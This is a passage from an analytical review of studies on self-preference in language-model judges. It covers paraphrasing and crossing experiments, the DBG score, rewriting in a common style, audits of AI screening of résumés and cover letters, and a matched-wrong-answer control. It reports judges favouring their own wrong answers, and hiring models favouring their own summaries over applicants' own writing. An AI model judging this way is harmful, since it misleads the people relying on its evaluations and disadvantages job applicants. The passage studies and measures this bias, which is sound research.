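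Suppose, in the logistic model from Chen, Wang and colleagues, that both answers are equally good and that agreement and style each add 1 to the score of the judge's own answer (these numbers are invented). The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(2), or 88%. If both answers share a style, the probability falls to σ(1), or 73%.

Self-preference can rise after the rewording if style had favoured the judge's answer in some pairs and the competitor's in others. Suppose style adds 2 to the judge's answer in 60% of pairs and 2 to the competitor's answer in the other 40%, perhaps because the competitor sometimes writes more clearly. The judge picks its own answer 95% of the time when style favours it and 27% of the time when style favours the competitor, which averages 68%. After the rewording, style favours neither answer, and the judge picks its own 73% of the time. Self-preference has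 risen by 5 percentage points, even though the judge agrees with its own answer no more strongly than before and style had favoured that answer on average.

Mahbub and Feng did not test whether the competitor's style had often led judges to reject answers they agreed with. They could have checked whether self-preference rose most against competitors whose writing other judges preferred most.

Dropping unstable verdicts may also have contributed, as it may have with synonym replacement. Rewording makes the two answers more alike, so more verdicts may change with the order of the answers and be dropped. If most of the dropped verdicts had previously gone to the competitor, the judge's rate of choosing its own answer would rise even if it never switched from the competitor's answer to its own.

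### Was the judge's style the only one left?

The paper doesn't report how similar the two answers were after the rewording, and its appendix includes neither the paraphrasing prompt nor the recognition prompt. A paraphrase usually keeps the original's order of points, choice of evidence and rough length. The judge's own answer may also read differently from its paraphrase because it wrote the first freely and the second by following another text. These differences could help a judge tell the answers apart. But the competitor's original wording gave it even more clues, so leftover style alone doesn't explain why recognition improved.

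Zhou and colleagues used a tighter control in their study of language bias. Both of their answers were in the judge's phrasing and differed only in the words carrying the answer. For the Starbusters question, the pair might be "The crew navigated by calculating the route" and "The crew navigated by sighting alien stars". A judge could not choose between these by style, and neither gives supporting reasons that could differ in quality. Paraphrasing by the judge kept each answer's reasons, so the arguments and evidence still differed.

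Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity either, so we don't know whether the rewording made the competitor's answer more predictable to the judges. If it did, the result is evidence against familiarity as the main cause. The familiarity account predicts that judges will favor the answer more once it is in their own wording, and they favored it less.

The rewording probably lowered the perplexity of the reasons for the judge, but it may not have. When a judge rewords an answer, it chooses words that are probable given the text it is rewording. When it later compares the answers, it sees the passage and the question instead, and the same words may be less probable. A judge that rates B as correct may also assign a low probability to an argument for A, however it is worded. All five main judges have public weights, so the perplexity of each reason could have been calculated before and after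 the rewording.

### Did the rewording weaken the right answer?

In the harmful cases, the judge rewords an argument for an option it did not choose. It may leave out evidence or state the point less firmly. The invented paraphrase of the Starbusters answer matches the judge's style well, but it drops Bayne's astrogation and the plotting of a course, which were the only evidence for A. A judge that then prefers B may do so because the argument for A is now weaker, regardless of its own answer. A small judge may also write less well than the competitor whose answer it rewords.

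Mahbub and Feng ran quality checks for synonym replacement but report no such checks for judge paraphrasing, which needs them more because it changes the whole reason instead of two words. They acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length. If a judge tends to choose the longer answer and its paraphrases shorten the competitor's answers, it will choose its own answer more often after the rewording.

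A weaker paraphrase could also explain why self-recognition rose. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to say they wrote whichever text seems better. If rewording makes the competitor's answer worse, the judge will more often prefer its own answer and more often identify it correctly, the same two increases that shared belief predicts.

A fairer version of the experiment would have the judge reword both answers, so that both could lose quality in the same way. The researchers say they did not explore rewording both reasons. Third-party judges could also compare the pairs before and after the rewording. If their preferences shifted away from the reworded answer as much as the judge's did, its loss of quality would be enough to explain the result.

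The choice of rewriter may matter too, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a study in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference.

### Recognising an answer when the judge worded both

After the judge paraphrases the competitor's answer, both answers are in the judge's words. When asked which one it wrote, the judge could reasonably answer "both", but the test counts only its original answer as correct. If the two styles are the same, the test measures whether the judge can tell which answer expresses the opinion it gave earlier.

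The judge could identify its own answer by solving the question again and picking the one that matches its solution, without remembering the original or recognising its style. Similarly, a student could find their own multiple-choice exam in a pile of typed copies by looking for the answers they would give.

The rise in self-recognition is therefore weak evidence that recognising authorship causes self-preference, because the judge's opinion could cause both. Feng concludes in the talk that researchers need to better understand how models recognise their own text.

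A model's own answer normally also expresses its own opinion, a problem that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* points out in a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues. Four models each answered questions using two passages, one found by a search system and one written by a model. The bias towards the model-written passage averaged 0.595 when the answering model had written it and 0.447 when another model had. But a model's passage restates what the model already believes, so this difference could come from agreement or from authorship.

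By contrast, the paper found a difference of only 0.019, which could be due to chance, in experiments where the competing texts described the same products, papers or films from the same facts. This fits the idea that a model favours its own text mainly when the text expresses its opinion. However, the two sets of experiments used different tasks and measures. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, passages by related models had nearly the same advantage, averaging 0.555. Related models may share both beliefs and style.

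Agreement with an earlier choice doesn't always produce self-preference. Chae and colleagues had judges rate ready-made story elements that the judges themselves had picked. The judges' preference for their own selections was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. Picking story elements is a matter of taste, though, and a judge may stick more firmly to its earlier choice when the question has a correct answer.

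If a judge prefers its own answers because it agrees with them, it should also favor its mistaken option when another model argues for it. Roytburg and colleagues later found that this was broadly the case when they used other models' wrong answers, including ones that made the same wrong choice as the judge.

### Crossing choices and reasons

To separate opinion from wording, Mahbub and Feng had each model write a reason for the other's option. They then showed the judge its own option with the reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's option with the reason written by the judge. The table shows this swap for the Starbusters question, still supposing that the judge wrongly chose B.

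| Version | Reason given for B, the judge's choice | Reason given for A, the competitor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Written by the judge | Written by the competitor |
| Judge paraphrasing | Written by the judge | The competitor's reason in the judge's words |
| Crossed | New reason by the competitor | New reason by the judge |

In the crossed version, the judge might write that "the text mentions that the crew worked out their course by calculation, which corresponds to option A". The competitor might write that the ship navigated by sighting alien stars, "as evidenced by the crew's observations". Each reason supports the option it appears with, so neither answer contradicts itself. If the judge still chooses B, its opinion affected the choice more than the wording did. If it switches to A, the researchers take this as a sign that its preference for its own wording had the stronger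 effect.

The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, chose the competitor's right option more often when it came with a reason the judge had written. The two weaker judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, did not favour their own wording, and chose their own wrong option more often when it came with the competitor's reason. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models are better at recognising their own answers and prefer them even when those answers support the other option.

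A simpler explanation for both results is that judges choose the option with the better reason. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 is the judge and Llama 3.1 8B the competitor. Crossing gives the right option a reason by the stronger model and the wrong option a reason by the weaker one, so DeepSeek-V3 should become more accurate. If the roles are reversed, the wrong option gets the stronger model's reason, so Llama 3.1 8B should become less accurate. The results match this pattern, which would occur even if no judge could recognise its own writing.

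The researchers later tried to control for the quality of the reasons. They assumed that the three stronger models write reasons of roughly similar, higher quality, and looked only at pairs in which both reasons came from those models. The judges still moved towards the option that had their own reason, but less than when the competitors included weaker models, so some of the original shift probably came from quality. The rest is better evidence that judges prefer their own wording, although the three models aren't equally good. If quality were the only cause, the poorest writer of the three should have moved away from its own wrong option, so a shift by all three judges towards their own wording would be strong evidence against this.

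In another check, they took questions that the judge had answered correctly and had a weaker model write the reason for the judge's option. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 still chose that option in more than half of the samples. This suggests that a judge's agreement with an option can outweigh a poor reason for it. But the option was also correct, and the passage was available to support it, so a competent judge might have chosen it regardless of its earlier answer.

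Even when the reasons are equally good, crossing options with reasons separates their effects but doesn't show why the judge prefers a particular reason. A judge's own reason will tend to use the evidence that most influences that judge, and its wording will probably be predictable to that judge. Either could change the verdict even if the judge doesn't recognise the text as its own.

For the stronger judges, the crossed experiment also seems to conflict with judge paraphrasing. Harmful self-preference rose when the judge reworded the competitor's reason for the right option, but fell when the judge wrote a new reason for that option. In the logistic model with invented numbers, both can happen without any change in the judge's opinion. If the style advantage follows the reason's writer, crossing moves it to the other option, so style favours the competitor's option in 60% of pairs and the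 judge's in 40%. The judge then picks its own option 54% of the time, compared with 68% for the original answers and 73% after judge paraphrasing.

Differences in the quality of the reasons could also reconcile the two results. A paraphrase keeps the competitor's argument and may lose some of its evidence, whereas a strong judge writing a new reason can make its best case. Third-party judges could help decide between these explanations by comparing the same reworded and crossed pairs. If their verdicts shifted in the same two directions, quality would be the likelier cause. Otherwise, the cause would have to be something specific to the original judge, such as its opinion or its response to its own wording.

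## Rewriting by other models: one common style, and the same résumé in different words

When a judge paraphrases its competitor's answer, only one of the two answers changes, and the result depends on how well the judge writes. Chen, Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by having a third model restyle both answers. Their open-ended questions had no answer key, so they also needed a way to measure self-preference without one.

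### The DBG score

They call their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. It builds on their logistic model, in which a judge with bias b picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality gap between the two answers. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). Subtracting one from the other and averaging over all questions gives the score:

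DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of gold judges gives them. The reasoning model QwQ-32B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 93.0% of the time, and the panel preferred them 92.4% of the time, so the DBG score is only 0.6 percentage points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, applies the same idea to rankings. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places.

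The subtraction doesn't completely remove the influence of quality. When the bias is small, the score is roughly b multiplied by the slope of the logistic curve at δ, and the curve is steepest when the answers are equally good. A bias of 0.8 adds 19 points to a judge's win rate when the answers are equal, but only 6 points when its own answer is already better by 2. Scores from pairs of models with very different quality gaps are therefore not on the same scale.

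The researchers also count wins instead of averaging probabilities across questions. For each question, they average each answer's probability over both orders, and the answer with the higher average wins. A judge that gave its own answer a probability of 0.52 on every question would therefore have a win rate of 100%. They defend counting wins as an approximation that works when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

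The DBG score is more misleading for a judge that guesses. Such a judge gives itself a win rate of 50%, so its score is 50 minus the win rate the panel gives it, and the worse its answers are, the more biased it looks. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model, scored 41.7 when judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B. Random guessing would have produced the same score if the panel had given the model's answers a win rate of about 8%. Roytburg and colleagues later re-analysed the data with this objection in mind.

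### Do the gold judges' own biases cancel?

The panel was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each has biases, and the score relies on these being small or averaging out to about zero. To make this more likely, the researchers chose gold judges from outside the model families they were testing, although one of those families, Gemma, is made by Google, as is Gemini.

Averaging cancels biases that point in different directions, but not a taste that all the gold judges share. For example, in the experiments re-analysed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Averaging these models' judgments would count their shared taste as quality. This is partly an advantage when measuring self-preference, because a taste the judge shares with every other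 model isn't a preference for its own answers.

To check the panel against people, the researchers had annotators compare the answers of two Llama chat models to 100 questions. The annotators gave the larger model a win rate of 63%, and the panel gave it 66%. The annotators and the panel agreed on 74 of the 100 questions. Two raters with those win rates would agree on about 54 by chance, so the agreement is moderate. For the DBG score, only the win rates have to match, and they were close because the disagreements nearly cancelled out. But with 26 disagreements in 100 questions, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, which is more than the DBG score of most of the larger models.

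The scores depend on which gold judges are on the panel. With all three, the base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have had no training as assistants, scored 0.4 and 21.6 when judging each other's answers. Removing DeepSeek-V3 raised the 70B model's score by 2.9 points, to 3.3, and lowered the 8B model's by the same amount, to 18.7.

The two DBG scores add up to 22.0 with either panel. Both models judged the same pairs, so whatever the panel adds to one model's win rate it takes from the other's. The total is therefore the sum of the two self-awarded win rates, minus 100. It can't be used to tell which model is more biased, but it doesn't depend on the gold judges.

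### One new style for both answers

For the rewriting experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues used 500 instructions from AlpacaEval and limited the answers to 200 words. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in each pair in an "attractive" or "humorous" style, and the judges then compared the rewritten answers. Because DeepSeek-V3 might have favoured its own rewrites, the researchers dropped it from the gold panel, which left two judges on the panel.

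| Pair and style | Judge | DBG before | DBG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base models, attractive | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| | Sum | 22.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen chat models, humorous | Qwen2.5 72B | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| | Sum | 10.4 | 7.1 |

All four scores fell, but none reached zero. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the changes for the two large models equal about 10 and 4 questions out of 500. If a judge and the panel disagree on a fifth of the questions, chance gives the DBG score a standard error of 2 points, so these two changes are weak evidence by themselves. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by the equivalent of nearly 60 questions, which is much too large a change to be due to chance.

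The researchers conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that content may account for the rest. But a rewrite may not remove every trace of the original author, so some of the rest could come from authorship. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. The patterns it relied on persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts. A common style therefore doesn't guarantee anonymity, although a trained classifier may detect traces that no judge reacts to.

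Chen, Wang and colleagues also made two models' styles more alike without a rewriter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations. The resulting models scored 2.1 and 1.1 when judging each other's answers, while the developers' own chat versions, which had different training data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. This agrees with the rewriting result, but it is weaker evidence about style because shared training also makes two models more alike in their opinions and how they judge.

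### Did the rewrite change more than the style?

To show that the rewriting had preserved the content, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They used these lists to plot the original and rewritten answers as points in two dimensions, and the two sets of points largely overlapped.

This is weak evidence, because five hundred answers about cooking, law and football will form much the same cloud of points after rewriting as long as each stays on its topic. The plot doesn't show how far each answer moved, and an embedding may barely change when a rewrite drops a step or reverses a claim. The plot also covers only answers by the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, which is not one of the four models in the table. Measuring the distance between each answer and its own rewrite would have been more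 informative, and asking people whether the two versions made the same points would have been better still.

A rewrite that keeps the content may still change the quality gap between answers. Base models often write untidy answers, and a strong chat model will tidy them up, which should help the weaker writer more. A smaller gap would raise the DBG score of a judge with a fixed bias, because bias decides more verdicts when the answers are close, but it lowers the score of a judge that guesses.

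Suppose (the win rates are invented) that Llama 3.1 8B always guesses, so it gives itself 50% of the wins, and that the panel gives its original answers 31.3%. Its DBG score is 50 − 31.3, or 18.7. If the rewrite improves its answers and the panel now gives them 42.8%, the score falls to 7.2. These match the published scores, although the judge's behaviour hasn't changed. The sum of the two models' scores also falls, because Llama 3.1 70B gives itself fewer wins when the other model's answers are closer in quality to its own. The largest fall in the experiment can therefore be explained without self-preference. This explanation can be tested by comparing the panel's win rates before and after the rewrite, and it fails if they hardly moved.

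A rewrite might also make the two answers hard to tell apart in every respect. The verdicts of both the judge and the panel would then move towards 50%, and the difference between them towards zero. These objections apply less to the Qwen results, because both models are chat models that write tidy answers, but the falls there are also much smaller.

### The same résumé in different words

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used descriptions of the same person's career, which can differ in wording while the facts stay the same. When two models answer a question independently, they may make different claims, and one of them may be wrong. Describing a career also involves no disputed question on which the judge could already have given an opinion.

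The experiment used 2,245 real résumés from 24 occupations, all written before language models were in wide use. Each of nine models read a résumé without its executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants introduce themselves, and wrote a new one of 30 to 80 words. A judge then saw only two summaries of the same résumé, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate. One summary was the judge's own, and the other was by the applicant or a different model.

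Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the percentage of pairs in which the judge picks its own summary minus the percentage in which it picks the other, so a gap of 98 points means it picks its own 99% of the time. Against human summaries, every judge except Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the nine, had a gap between 26 and 98 points.

The two versions describe the same career but include different facts. In one of the published examples, the applicant writes that they want a customer service job and are friendly and analytical. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé mentions a university degree, fluency in two languages and experience in four occupations. A recruiter who saw only these two paragraphs would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o's.

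The researchers tried to control for such differences with a regression on features of the two summaries, including length, tone, word types and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The regression estimates β, the log-odds that the judge picks its own summary when the measured features are equal. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%, a gap of 82 points.

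In a second version, each model revised the applicant's own summary, with instructions to improve the wording, keep every claim, add nothing and stay close to the original length. The table gives the gap in percentage points for both versions, calculated from the published values of β.

| Judge | New summary against human | Revised summary against human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
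| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The revised summaries test wording better, because they are supposed to contain only the applicant's facts. The gaps are smaller than for the new summaries but still large for every big model. They may be smaller partly because the new summaries add facts and partly because the revisions keep some human phrasing. However, the models were instructed to make the text clearer and more polished, so a fair judge should often prefer the revision.

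Xu and colleagues also hired 18 people to compare pairs of summaries from the first version. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each consistently picked their own summary even when the annotators had preferred the applicant's. There must be few such cases, with only three annotators for each comparison and 30 pairs per annotator, but they do show that the judges' choices differ from those of human readers.

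To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated a shortlist. They sampled five candidates and entered each one twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge. They then asked the judge to select four of the ten entries. Averaged over three judges, entries with the judge's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting.

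### A taste for its own text, or for any model's?

In these experiments, no judge chose between a human summary and one by another model. If GPT-4o likes DeepSeek-V3's summaries as much as its own, its 82-point gap measures a preference for model-written text and may have little to do with GPT-4o being the author. This explanation is likely, because five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

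Pairs of summaries by two models are more informative, because each model can act as the judge. The sum that removed the gold panel from the DBG scores also cancels any preference the two judges share, leaving only any tendency of each to favour itself. The table converts the regression results for revised summaries into the share of pairs in which each judge picked its own summary.

| Pair | First model picks its own | Second model picks its own | Sum minus 100 |
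|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 61.6% | 39.5% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o | 66.7% | 37.4% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 53.2% | 7.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 appears to favour itself against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o also prefers DeepSeek-V3's revisions. The same is true of Llama 3.3 70B. The last pair is the only one in which each judge leans towards its own text. For the newly written summaries, the corresponding sums are −2.9, 0.8 and 8.7. The cancellation is only approximate because the researchers fitted a separate regression for each judge.

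The controls may also remove too much. They include tone, pronouns and function words, which are part of a model's style, so a judge that favours itself because of its style will look fairer after the adjustment. Without controls, the sums for new summaries are about −6 for DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o, 23 for Llama with GPT-4o and 31 for DeepSeek-V3 with Llama. In both pairs that include Llama, Llama chose almost evenly. A preference for its own text may have offset the other model's better writing, or it may have detected no difference. Human verdicts don't show which, because they put Llama's bias when paired with GPT-4o at 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

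Xu and colleagues attribute the preference to self-recognition, and they tested two remedies based on that explanation. The first was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text. It reduced the gap against human summaries from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. The instruction concerns AI text in general, so it should work just as well on a judge that favors any model's writing, not only its own.

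The second remedy was a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models, which reduced the gaps to between 23 and 30 points. But two voters choosing at random would halve any gap, because both would disagree with the judge, and so overrule it, a quarter of the time. Most of the improvement could therefore come from adding random votes, whatever the cause of the bias.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit that includes the kind of comparison Xu and colleagues left out. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same 500 pairings of candidates and jobs, and nine of them scored every letter from one to ten. The judges largely agreed about which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash an average of 0.45 points higher than the same candidate's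 other letters, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B 0.53 points lower.

When the judges also saw the candidate's CV, these differences shrank and self-preference became easier to see. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters, but three other judges scored their own letters above the average they gave for the same candidates: Gemini 3.5 Flash by 0.14 points, GPT-5-mini by 0.19 and DeepSeek V4 Flash by 0.22. But all nine judges combined also rated these three models' letters above average, by 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10 points respectively. Subtracting those figures leaves 0.02, 0.07 and 0.12 points on a ten-point scale that could be self-preference.

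To find out what the judges were reacting to, Pagan and colleagues then measured 20 features of each letter, such as word count, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. After accounting for the job, the candidate and each judge's strictness, they found that these features explained 91.0% of the remaining explainable variation, and the writer's identity explained 91.1%. This leaves little room for judges to be recognising a writer by some unmeasured trait. It is compatible with judges favouring particular features that they also tend to produce. However, the feature they rewarded most strongly was similarity to the job advertisement, which depends as much on content as on style.

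### Why one rewrite lowered the preference and the other raised it

Rewriting answers in a common style lowered self-preference, whereas Mahbub and Feng found that paraphrasing by the judge raised it. Both methods make the two answers more alike in style, so a preference for the judge's own style should have weakened in both experiments. The experiments differ in at least four other ways.

| | Judge paraphrasing | Common-style rewriting | Has a test isolated this difference? |
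|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reading questions on which the answers choose different options | Open-ended requests | Only in part |
| Rewriter | The judge | DeepSeek-V3 | No |
| Answer changed | The competitor's | Both | No |
| Measure | Accuracy when the judge's own answer is wrong | Judge's win rate for itself minus the panel's | Only in part |

If judges prefer their own answers because they agree with them, the effect of removing style differences should depend on the task. On a reading question with one right answer, the two answers disagree by design, and they still disagree after being rewritten in the same style. Two replies to a request for a packing list may say much the same thing, so once they share a style, the judge has little left to agree or disagree with. Mahbub and Feng exchanged the reasons for the two options and found signs that opinion and wording both affect verdicts.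 But neither research group tried its rewrite on the other's questions.

The measures can move in opposite directions even when the judge and the questions are the same. Suppose a judge's answer is the better one on 60 questions out of 100. Before a rewrite, it picks its own answer on 58 of those 60 and on 12 of the other 40. Its DBG score is 10, because it picks its own answer 70 times in all, and its rate of harmful self-preference is 30%. After the rewrite, it picks its own answer on 50 of the 60 and 16 of the 40. The DBG score improves to 6, although the judge is now less accurate on both kinds of question and its harmful self-preference has risen to 40%.

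Synonym replacement lowered harmful self-preference on the same reading questions, so neither the task nor the measure can be the whole explanation. It changes the text much less than common-style rewriting does, though, so the task could still matter once a rewrite removes most of the difference in style. Synonym replacement and common-style rewriting share two features that judge paraphrasing lacks. An outside model did the rewriting, and the judge's own answer was among the texts that changed. Both were true of the restyled computer code, which also made judges more accurate about their own failures.

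Each of these features suggests a different reason for the rise under judge paraphrasing. If the choice of rewriter matters, judges may have written poor paraphrases of arguments they disagreed with, and a neutral rewriter would have represented the competitor's answer more fairly. If it matters which answer is rewritten, any rewrite may weaken an answer and make the unchanged one look better by comparison. That would also explain the effect of synonym replacement, although third-party judges and human annotators noticed little loss of quality in that case.

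An experiment on one set of reading questions could separate the effect of who rewrites from the effect of which answers are rewritten. The judge would reword only the competitor's answer in one condition and both answers in another, and an outside model would repeat both conditions. If self-preference rose whenever the judge did the rewriting, the first thing to check would be the quality of its paraphrases. If it rose whenever only the competitor's answer was reworded, the likelier cause would be damage from rewriting in general. A rise in all four conditions would favour shared belief, since the judge's opinion would persist regardless of which model reworded which answers.

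## Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer

Whenever a judge chose its own wrong answer, the rewriting experiments on reading questions counted it as harmful self-preference. But a judge may choose a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. To see how much authorship matters, we need to know how often the same judge would choose another model's wrong answer to the same question.

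### Strong judges and their own mistakes

Chen, Wei and colleagues, who introduced the measure of harmful self-preference, used three tasks with checkable answers: the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge from MMLU, and short Python problems from MBPP+, where a program must pass a set of tests. Eleven judges from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven competitors, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o.

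Models that solved more problems were also better judges. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the correlation between a model's accuracy at the task and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for programming. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. When Llama 3.3 70B chose its own answer on these questions, that answer was correct 97% of the time in mathematics, 89% on facts and 81% in programming.

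The results look worse when the judge was wrong and the competitor was right. The table shows how often five of the judges chose their own answer in these cases.

| Judge | Mathematics | Facts | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

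On mathematics and factual questions, stronger models tended to choose their own wrong answers more often, but the trend was weak in programming. The researchers conclude that more capable models are also more confident in their own answers, including wrong ones.

Some of these percentages come from very few cases. Each is an unweighted average over the seven competitors. Qwen2.5 72B's 86% in mathematics combines about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small with 100% against each of the five others, and there can't be many problems that Mistral 7B solves and Qwen2.5 72B fails. The published tables must also contain an error, because they show Qwen2.5 72B choosing all of its own wrong answers against Phi-3.5 Mini in mathematics and also being right every time it chose itself.

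### A control for hard questions

Guessing could produce many of these choices, and it is the explanation that Roytburg and colleagues favour. They compare a judge that failed a question to a student who couldn't solve a problem in an open-ended exam and then sees the same problem as multiple choice.

Their control keeps the question and the competitor's right answer, but puts a matched wrong answer by another model in place of the judge's own. The excess is the difference between the two results, averaged over the questions the judge failed:

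excess = average of [P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses the matched wrong answer)]

Both probabilities come from comparisons with the same right answer, shown in both orders. If several other models also failed the question, the second probability is an average over their answers. Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Own wrong answer | Matched wrong answers | Difference |
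|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 (average of 0.90 and 0.70) | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

This judge chooses its own wrong answer 60% of the time and would choose another model's wrong answer in its place 55% of the time, so only 5 points, or about 8% of the apparent favouritism, depend on which wrong answer it sees. A paired t-test checks whether this excess could be due to chance by dividing it by its standard error. The standard error here is also 5 points, so t is 1, which is far too small to be significant with three questions.

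### How much self-preference is left

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 37,448 comparisons, reproducing the experiments of four earlier studies on nine datasets. They report that only 10.4% of the self-preference exceeded the baseline. The table gives some of their results in percent, with the middle column calculated by subtraction.

| Task | Judge | Own wrong or worse answer | Matched answer | Excess |
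|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Open-ended requests | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 2 9B | 40.8 | 42.4 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Facts | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| Facts | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 28.6 | 1.0 |
| News summaries (CNN) | GPT-4 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

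Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose DBG score of 41.7 had suggested extreme favouritism, chose its own worse answers and other models' worse answers equally often, about half the time, as a judge that guesses would. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B still clearly favoured their own wrong answers on some tasks. These results rest on small samples. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, was tested on only 20 failed mathematics problems.

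The researchers describe their main result, 89.6%, both as the share of self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for and as a reduction in measurement error. The 10.4% figure is the remainder. The 89.6% matches, to within a tenth of a percentage point, the simple average of the percentage reductions in 50 experiments, leaving out the four on news summaries. Including those four would raise the average to about 93.5%.

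Some judges preferred the matched answers to their own, so their reductions were larger than 100%. These judges offset the ones that favoured themselves, so few judges are close to the average. For Qwen2.5 32B on open-ended requests, more than half of the original figure remained. Dividing the mean excess across the 50 experiments (4.8 percentage points) by the mean original figure (38.8%) gives a similar overall result, with about 12% remaining.

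They also report that 51% of the findings stayed statistically significant, and elsewhere that 50% lost significance. Both figures describe roughly the same result, since the excess was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 experiments. So about half of the experiments still show some self-preference, but it is usually much smaller than it first appeared. They also report that 44% of the experiments showed no bias or negative bias, but the detailed results show 21 such experiments, or 39%.

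The 10% is a share of the judge's votes for its own wrong answers, not of the bias that earlier researchers measured by comparing judges with human voters or third-party judges. The two differ because those comparisons had already removed some of the ordinary errors.

### Guesses and confident mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the baseline to uncertainty, but their test can't distinguish a guess from a confident mistake. It shows only that the judge would have chosen a wrong answer about as often if another model had written it. A judge that is confident in the wrong answer would give the same result whenever the matched answer makes the same mistake. In that case, confidence in a shared mistake would explain the result better than guessing.

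Some judges were clearly not guessing. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 32B chose its own wrong answers over Mistral 7B's right ones with a probability of nearly 100%. When its answers were replaced with matched wrong answers from other models, the probability was still 94%. The other models may have made the same errors, or Mistral 7B may have explained its right answers badly.

The researchers also measured how uncertain the votes were, using entropy. For a judge that chooses one answer with probability p, the entropy is

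H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. On the questions a judge had failed, its votes had about the same entropy whether grading its own answer or a matched one, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. This suggests that authorship has little effect on a judge's confidence. It doesn't show that the judges were unsure, because a judge that was confident in both cases would produce the same pattern. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges were less certain on the questions they had failed than on the others, but the average gap was only about 0.1 bits.

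### What the control means for synonyms and paraphrases

One of the four reproduced studies was that of Mahbub and Feng, who had replaced words in the judge's own answers to reading questions. Roytburg and colleagues re-tested three of their five main judges on the original, unedited answers:

| Judge | Own wrong answer | Matched wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
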